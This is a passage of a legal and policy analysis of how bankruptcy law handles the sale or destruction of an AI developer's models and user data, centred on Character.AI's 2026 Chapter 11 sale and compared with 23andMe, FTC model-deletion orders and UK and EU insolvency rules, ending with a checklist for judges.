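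Turning away a foreign buyer also costs the creditors money. If a foreign company offers $60 million for a model and the best domestic offer is $40 million, the creditors lose $20 million, and they will argue that the danger of selling abroad is exaggerated. The government could pay them the difference, which might be cheap compared with the harm. But if sellers knew the government would pay, they could invite inflated foreign offers that nobody expected to go through.

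## Selling or closing a bankrupt developer

A developer that has filed for bankruptcy needs a judge's permission to sell its models, and anyone with a stake in the sale can object. The court can also force the company to answer questions that outsiders could not get answered before. But the court works fast and mainly for the benefit of creditors, and its rules protect personal data much better than they guard against dangerous weights. The best example so far is Character.AI's bankruptcy, which was still before a Delaware court on 5 December 2026.

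### From filing to closing

When a company files under Chapter 11, the law immediately stops most creditors from suing it, seizing its property or collecting old debts. This pause, called the automatic stay, prevents a cloud provider that the developer owes money from taking the model weights as payment.

The pause has an exception for governments enforcing safety or consumer protection laws. Suppose a state proves that a chatbot company illegally collected children's data, and wins a $5 million penalty and an order to stop. The company has to obey the order, but the state must wait for its money along with the other creditors. The exception could matter to Character.AI because, as Jones recounts, Kentucky's attorney general accuses it of using children's emotional disclosures to improve its model without parental consent.

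A company losing money every day usually wants to sell its assets quickly. Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code allows this if the judge approves. The company normally starts by signing a contract with an opening bidder, known as a stalking horse, whose offer becomes the minimum price. If another bidder wins, the stalking horse receives a break-up fee. In the Character.AI case, Disney bid $20 million with a $700,000 break-up fee, and a rival had to offer at least $21.7 million to beat it, according to Rijo (2026), in *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*.

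| Step | What happens | Character.AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | The pause on creditors begins, and managers usually stay | 12 October |
| Request to sell | The company proposes bidding rules and may name an opening bidder | 13 October, with Disney |
| Bidding rules | The judge sets the deadlines, the fees and the conditions for bidding | 4 November |
| Second opening bid | A company may do this if it is selling its assets in parts | 14 November, for the app and user data |
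| Auction | Qualified bidders compete | 1 December |
| Sale hearing | The judge hears objections and approves, changes or refuses the sale | 7–8 December |
| Closing | The buyer pays and receives the assets | Expected around 31 December |

Buyers like these sales because they generally receive the assets "free and clear" of the seller's debts and most claims against it. If no buyer appears, the company can close under Chapter 11 or move to Chapter 7, where a trustee sells the remaining assets.

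### Limits on getting the best price

Whoever runs a bankrupt company has a duty to get as much as possible for its creditors. A manager who gives a model to a charity, for example, should expect a legal challenge. Other laws limit this duty in four main ways.

The first limit protects personal data. If a company's privacy policy forbids giving personal information to outsiders, the company can sell that information only if the sale fits the policy or the judge approves it. The judge can approve the sale only after a consumer privacy ombudsman has advised on it, and must find that nobody has shown it would break other laws.

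Laws about who may buy something also still apply in bankruptcy. In 2025 the genetic testing company 23andMe argued that a permissive privacy policy let it ignore state limits on selling personal data. The judge rejected this in the *Memorandum Opinion* of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, noting that bankruptcy does not cancel laws restricting sales of firearms, controlled substances and human organs. The same reasoning would help a state that banned the sale of dangerous model weights to unapproved buyers. But the main AI safety laws contain no such ban, so for now a judge would have little to enforce.

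Customers' licences are a third limit. If a bankrupt supplier abandons a software licence, the customer can usually keep using the version it has as long as it keeps paying, but it loses updates and support. A hospital that runs a licensed model on its own computers could therefore keep using it, while one with only hosted access has no copy to keep and would get only a claim for damages. Either hospital should read the proposed sale order, because courts have disagreed about whether a "free and clear" sale can end the rights of customers who don't object.

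The fourth limit is that a bankruptcy trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards. Bankruptcy law lets trustees abandon property that costs more to keep than it is worth, but the Supreme Court set this limit by five votes to four in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986). The case involved Quanta Resources, a waste oil company that went bankrupt in the early 1980s. Its trustee abandoned a site in New York where more than 70,000 gallons of contaminated oil sat in leaking containers, removed the guards, and shut down the fire protection system. New York had to spend about $2.5 million cleaning up.

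A server holding dangerous model weights resembles Quanta's site because both become more dangerous when the guards leave. But the Court added that the danger must be imminent and identifiable. Leaking oil clearly meets that test, but a lawyer for the creditors could argue that a model harms nobody until someone steals it and uses it. *Midlantic* also restricts only abandonment, so it does not stop a trustee from selling the weights to a careless buyer.

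### Character.AI in court

Character.AI was dealing with Disney before it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The court notice reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* mentions an agreement between the two companies dated 18 September, with terms on exclusivity and advance payment. The day after filing, Character.AI named Disney as the opening bidder for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of its technology and for certain legal claims. Disney did not want the app or the users' chats, so it was unclear for a month who might get them.

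Almost at once, on 14 October, a coalition of 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice with the court. The states cited the 2.1 million Character.ai accounts registered to minors and wanted any buyer to respect users' choices to opt out (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*).

On 27 October the US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, asked for a privacy ombudsman. Smalley (2026) describes its reasons in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*. Character.AI had updated its privacy policy on 1 July, while it was already looking for a buyer. The policy allowed the company to transfer personal data if it was sold, but the chatbot told users who asked that it would share nothing without their explicit permission. The company argued that its policy already allowed the transfer.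 At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon did not require an ombudsman but encouraged the company to consider one (*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, 2026).

The judge also indicated that he would overrule the objections to the bidding rules, but the final rules dropped a paragraph that would have treated a creditor's silence as consent to the sale. On 5 November the company published a standard contract for prospective buyers of its remaining assets. The contract included none of the nine conditions that the states had by then set for a buyer of the platform and its data, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026).

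Smirks and Pangs, the eventual buyer, was formed in Delaware on 13 November. The next day, Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder for the app, the AI models and the user data. Smirks and Pangs offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take over some liabilities. The signed contract's promises about user consent and age checks were Character.AI's rather than the buyer's, and they lapsed when the sale closed, Rijo reports. The contract also required a court order that would let the chats move without further consent, protect the buyer from claims over past conversations, and impose on the buyer only the duties it had accepted.

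Later that month, the court changed course and, at the states' urging, ordered the appointment of an ombudsman to review any sale of accounts, chats or AI-related assets (Nguyen, 2026, *Keeping Kids Safe*, Oregon Department of Justice). The US Trustee chose Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert, on 18 November, 19 days before the sale hearing.

Two days later, the coalition, which had grown to 42 attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia, filed a broader objection. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, explains that, besides chats, the proposed sale covered IP addresses, location data and the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. A list of emotionally vulnerable users could be worth more to a blackmailer than the chats. The attorneys general argued that state law barred the sale of chats that users had written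 as minors or that contained sensitive information. They wanted the judge to reject the terms or at least exclude this material, and to refuse Smirks and Pangs its $350,000 break-up fee.

Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure could reveal its investment strategy to competitors. Harrison Dupré reports that the judge insisted on disclosure, and the company named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

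Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. The News International lists the app, the brand, the AI models, 58 contracts for servers and AI infrastructure, and user accounts and chats among the assets. Disney's $20 million brings the cash to $44.7 million, but the company owed at least $50 million when it filed. Any safety condition that lowers the price therefore takes money from creditors who already expect a loss.

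One important term had changed by then. The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that no accounts or data of under-18 users will go to the buyer. It also says that the buyer wants to keep the platform running and needs adults' chats so that they can continue their conversations. That is a fair point, since a privacy rule that deleted every account would erase years of chats and hurt some of the users it was meant to protect.

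The exclusion has gaps, though. Some children will have lied about their age. Someone who wrote to a chatbot at 16 and is now 19 has an adult account, so as the company describes it, the exclusion would not cover those early chats. The company's models, which are part of the sale, may also have learned from minors' conversations. In its announcement, the company did not explain what will happen to the minors' data it keeps, or who will protect it once the business is gone.

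As of 5 December the judge had not ruled, and the hearing was due to start two days later. The buyer, Smirks and Pangs, has publicly committed to high privacy and safety standards, but users would be much safer if the judge wrote specific duties into the sale order. The buyer could then refuse to close, but the judge has some leverage because a second bidder, Immersive Holdings LLC, has agreed to buy the platform if the first deal fails.

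The cash price rose to almost two and a half times the opening offer even with the minors' accounts excluded. Competition between bidders probably explains the increase, and a stricter condition might have cost the seller more. Still, the result is evidence against the claim that any limit on user data will ruin a sale.

### What 23andMe got and what it gave up

The closest earlier case is 23andMe, which went bankrupt in March 2025. It held genetic data from roughly 15 million people, according to *Connecticut Enters Multistate Legal Fight to Protect Genetic Information* (Connecticut Attorney General's Office, 2025). About 1.9 million customers deleted their accounts during the case, leaving around 13 million when the judge considered the sale.

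| | 23andMe | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Opening bid | $52 million | $10 million for the platform |
| Winning bid | $305 million | Over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash |
| Buyer | A nonprofit led and funded by 23andMe's co-founder | A new company backed by an investment firm |
| Time for the ombudsman | About six weeks from the court's order to the report | 19 days from appointment to hearing |
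| Buyer's privacy duties | Keep the existing policy and let customers delete their data permanently | None in the contract signed in November |
| Result | Approved in June 2025 | Undecided on 5 December 2026 |

The 23andMe ombudsman, law professor Neil Richards, could not say with certainty that the sale complied with the company's privacy promises or state genetic privacy laws. He recommended asking every customer for separate consent or, alternatively, letting the buyer hold the data but not use it until customers agreed. The judge adopted neither recommendation but approved a deal in which the buyer promised not to share personal data with insurers and agreed to limits on reselling the company.

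A second option would work well for AI developers that store users' private chats. Users could keep their accounts, and the buyer could be barred from training on their old conversations or using them for advertising until each user agreed. The buyer could delete the chats of anyone who had not logged in after a year.

The judge in the 23andMe case had a reason, unusual in such cases, to want a high price. The company's main creditors were customers whose data hackers had stolen in 2023, so selling all customers' data would help compensate many of the people whose data was being sold. Most Character.AI users are not its creditors, so they would gain nothing from a higher price.

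The judge ruled that whether the law requires an ombudsman depends only on the privacy policy in force on the day of filing, while acknowledging that a company could change its policy shortly beforehand. Character.AI's July update is the kind of change that makes this rule worrying in AI cases, although a Missouri ruling does not bind a Delaware judge.

Several states required companies to get customers' consent before transferring their genetic data. 23andMe moved its assets into a new subsidiary and sold that subsidiary to the buyer. If it had instead used a reorganisation plan to give the buyer ownership of the original company, the data would never have moved and the consent laws would not have applied. A state that wants to control who gets dangerous weights should therefore regulate changes in a developer's ownership as well as transfers of the weights.

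### Orders to destroy a model

The states in the Character.AI case also asked the judge to exclude AI models trained on certain sensitive data. They cited two orders that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obtained against companies that had collected data improperly. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo ran a weight loss service for children. A 2022 order required them to destroy data from children under 13 and any models or algorithms built with it. An earlier order required the photo app Everalbum to destroy models it built with users' biometric information.

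The argument for destroying the model is that deleting only the data would let a company keep much of the benefit of breaking the law. However, a large model may have been trained on billions of documents, and the unlawful ones may be a tiny fraction. Destroying the whole model to remove the influence of a few conversations would seem disproportionate if the company could remove it another way, but nobody can yet reliably prove that such influence is gone from a large model.

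Destroying Character.AI's models might lose fairly little of value, because a buyer could start again from the open models that the company adapted and train them on chats from consenting adults. Jones notes that Character.AI told its proposed buyer it had kept records of where each model's transferred training data came from. If those records are accurate, the judge could exclude the affected models and allow the sale of the others.

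The FTC orders are only a partial precedent. WW, Kurbo and Everalbum all settled with the agency, and because they were not bankrupt, their creditors had no reason to oppose the destruction of their models. Character.AI's creditors have a reason to object, because the models are part of what the buyer is paying for. The orders also punished the unlawful use of data, but a model trained entirely on lawful data could still be good at designing pathogens.

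### A model too dangerous for an ordinary auction

Suppose the company that had $12 million and six weeks left has now filed for bankruptcy. Its main asset is a model with specialised biological knowledge, which its safety team believed could help someone make a dangerous virus. The company owes its creditors $60 million. A company formed last week offers $50 million for the weights. An established drug maker offers $35 million and agrees to keep them under a key shared with outsiders. The former head of safety wants the court to delete the weights.

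The bankruptcy judge may never hear that the model is dangerous. The law provides for a privacy ombudsman when a company sells personal data, but it has no equivalent for dangerous technology. Managers may not raise the issue because they want a high price, and calling the model a biological hazard would scare off respectable buyers. The safety team, which could have warned the court, may already have left. State officials might not notice the danger either. More than 40 attorneys general noticed Character.AI because it had millions of users, including children in nearly every state, but a specialised biology model could have a few dozen customers and no public profile.

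The US Trustee, a state attorney general, a federal agency, or a creditor or employee with a claim could tell the judge about the danger. The judge can appoint a technical expert, or an examiner to investigate the company. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX that a judge must appoint an examiner on request if the company has more than $5 million of certain unsecured debts. That ruling binds bankruptcy courts in Delaware. But debts for goods and services do not count towards the $5 million, so a judge might not have to appoint an examiner for an AI developer that mostly owes money to its cloud provider.

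When a hospital or nursing home goes bankrupt, the court normally appoints a patient care ombudsman, a role Congress created, to check on patients and report to the judge at least every 60 days. A law could provide a model safety ombudsman for any bankrupt developer whose models exceed a certain level of capability. This person would need secure access to the models and the right to warn the judge in private, because bankruptcy files are usually public and a detailed account of what the models can do would be useful to a terrorist. Judges can already seal some sensitive documents, but the rules mostly protect trade secrets and individuals.

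The next decision is who may bid. Character.AI's sale notice used the common wording "higher or otherwise better offers", so the company could choose the drug maker's $35 million bid if it explained why that bid was better. The creditors would get $15 million less than the anonymous bidder offered and would probably object. The company could reply that the anonymous bidder's deal might collapse when regulators found out who was behind it. That argument would be much stronger if the bidding rules had required every bidder to name its owners and prove it could guard the weights. Any bidder that failed to do so would be kept out of the auction, and creditors would have no $50 million offer to compare with the drug maker's.

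Lenders need to meet the same conditions. A lender with a claim on the weights can usually bid the debt it is owed instead of cash. If the biggest lender had a $55 million loan secured on the model, it could use that debt to outbid both companies and then sell the weights privately. The judge can restrict such bids for good cause, and the model's danger seems a reasonable one, but the lender would certainly contest the restriction.

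Bidders also want to inspect what they are buying. The company should let them test the model through hosted access, with its safeguards on and every request logged. Nobody should receive the weights until the sale has closed, so that losing bidders have nothing to copy. A non-exclusive licence like Disney's can also give another company a second copy, which is harmless for most entertainment software but a bad way to sell a biology model.

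A custody agreement signed before bankruptcy may not fully survive it. Bankruptcy law generally gives a company no greater rights than it had before, so a permanent rule that nobody can move the weights without two outside keyholders has a reasonable chance of surviving. A limit that begins when the company has less than six months of cash is more vulnerable, because creditors could argue that it depends on the company's financial condition. This is another reason to put permanent limits on the most dangerous models while the developer is financially healthy.

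A keyholder could probably refuse to hand over its part of the key while the judge considered the question. The Supreme Court decided in *City of Chicago v. Fulton* (2021) that simply keeping a bankrupt person's property does not violate the automatic stay's ban on taking control of it. The judge might still order the keyholder to surrender its part.

### Whether the judge can order deletion

The simplest way for the company to delete the model is to ask permission. Creditors would object to losing $35 million, but their objection would be weaker if the alternative buyers had withdrawn or if open models had made the weights nearly worthless. A government could also pay the creditors something to agree.

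A bankruptcy judge can refuse a dangerous sale, insist on conditions or exclude the model from the sale. It is much less clear whether the judge could order the model destroyed just because it might be misused, if the company has not asked for that. The judge can issue orders that help carry out the Bankruptcy Code but cannot use that power to create a general safety law.

Bankruptcy's pause on lawsuits does not stop a government from enforcing public safety rules, so a state with a suitable law could ask a court to make the company lock or destroy the weights. But no US law clearly gives a state that power over a model with dangerous biological knowledge. A state would probably have to rely on consumer protection or public nuisance law, and a court could take months to decide whether either applied.

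If the model did not sell, a trustee who wanted to save money might stop paying for the servers and return the weights to an empty company with no staff. A state could cite *Midlantic* to argue that this would abandon a public hazard, particularly if state law required the developer to secure its weights. California's SB 53 comes closest to such a requirement, but the trustee could answer that it regulates developers' planning and does not identify this particular model as a hazard. The legal question would be new, and a judge could settle it much faster with a clear law to apply.

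Deletion also costs money, because someone has to find the copies, collect sworn statements and guard the files until the work is finished. These costs can count as expenses of the bankruptcy, which the company pays before its older unsecured debts. A lender with a claim on all the company's cash may still have to agree to the spending, so the judge should settle the security budget at the start of the case.

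When a bankrupt hospital cannot afford to store patients' files, federal law requires the trustee to notify patients and wait a year before destroying unclaimed files. Electronic records must be destroyed in a way that makes them impossible to recover. Congress could extend this rule to unsold chat histories, with a much shorter wait, because a company with no income has trouble protecting a database for a year.

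### Britain and the EU

One clear advantage of British insolvency law is that a licensed insolvency practitioner, called an administrator, takes control of a company in administration, whereas US Chapter 11 normally leaves the managers in charge. The administrator can change the passwords on the first day. However, few administrators would know which passwords protect the weights, and an uncooperative engineer could mislead them. Administrators must also usually seek the best result for creditors, unless a special regime puts public service first.

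Britain is stricter about sales to insiders. Since 2021, an administrator who wants to sell most of a company to its directors or other connected people within the first eight weeks needs either the creditors' approval or a report from an independent evaluator. That would make it harder for a founder to buy back a model cheaply. But the evaluator considers whether the price and terms are reasonable, and has no duty to assess whether the founder would use the model safely.

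English law also gives less protection than *Midlantic* against abandoning a hazard. In 1999 the Court of Appeal allowed a liquidator to give up a waste management licence, along with its continuing duties, because the licence was a burden on the company. A liquidator might similarly try to give up a dangerous model that nobody wanted to buy.

EU countries have their own insolvency procedures but share data protection law, which still applies when an administrator sells a database. The buyer needs a lawful reason to use people's chats, and a bankruptcy alone does not provide one. Jones points out that Europe's data protection authorities have identified deleting a model as a possible remedy for unlawful training on personal data. Data protection law may therefore protect Character.AI's European users better than the US ombudsman would, if a European regulator acts before the sale closes.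 It does not protect anyone from a dangerous model that was trained on lawful data.

### A checklist for a judge or trustee

1. On the first day, order the company to keep its logs and list every copy of its weights and user data, including copies held by partners.
2. Approve money for the people who guard them before approving bonuses or a sale.
3. Question the heads of security and safety under oath, including those who have recently left. Ask what the models can do and whether anyone has copied them.
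4. Appoint the privacy ombudsman before choosing an opening bidder, so that the contract can include the ombudsman's advice.
5. If the company has a powerful model, appoint a technical expert and tell the relevant state and federal agencies before setting the bidding rules.
6. Make every bidder, including lenders and backup bidders, name its owners and funders and explain how it would protect the assets.
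7. Keep the weights out of the documents that bidders inspect, and give them monitored hosted access instead.
8. Write the buyer's duties into the sale order and make them binding on later owners. A promise in a press release is not enough.
9. Keep the usual 14-day delay between approving a sale and closing it. Judges often waive the delay to help the buyer, but an appeal cannot bring back weights that the buyer has already copied.
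10. Decide what happens to everything the buyer leaves behind. Do not close the case until a named person has sworn that the company deleted it, or has locked it away with enough money to guard it.
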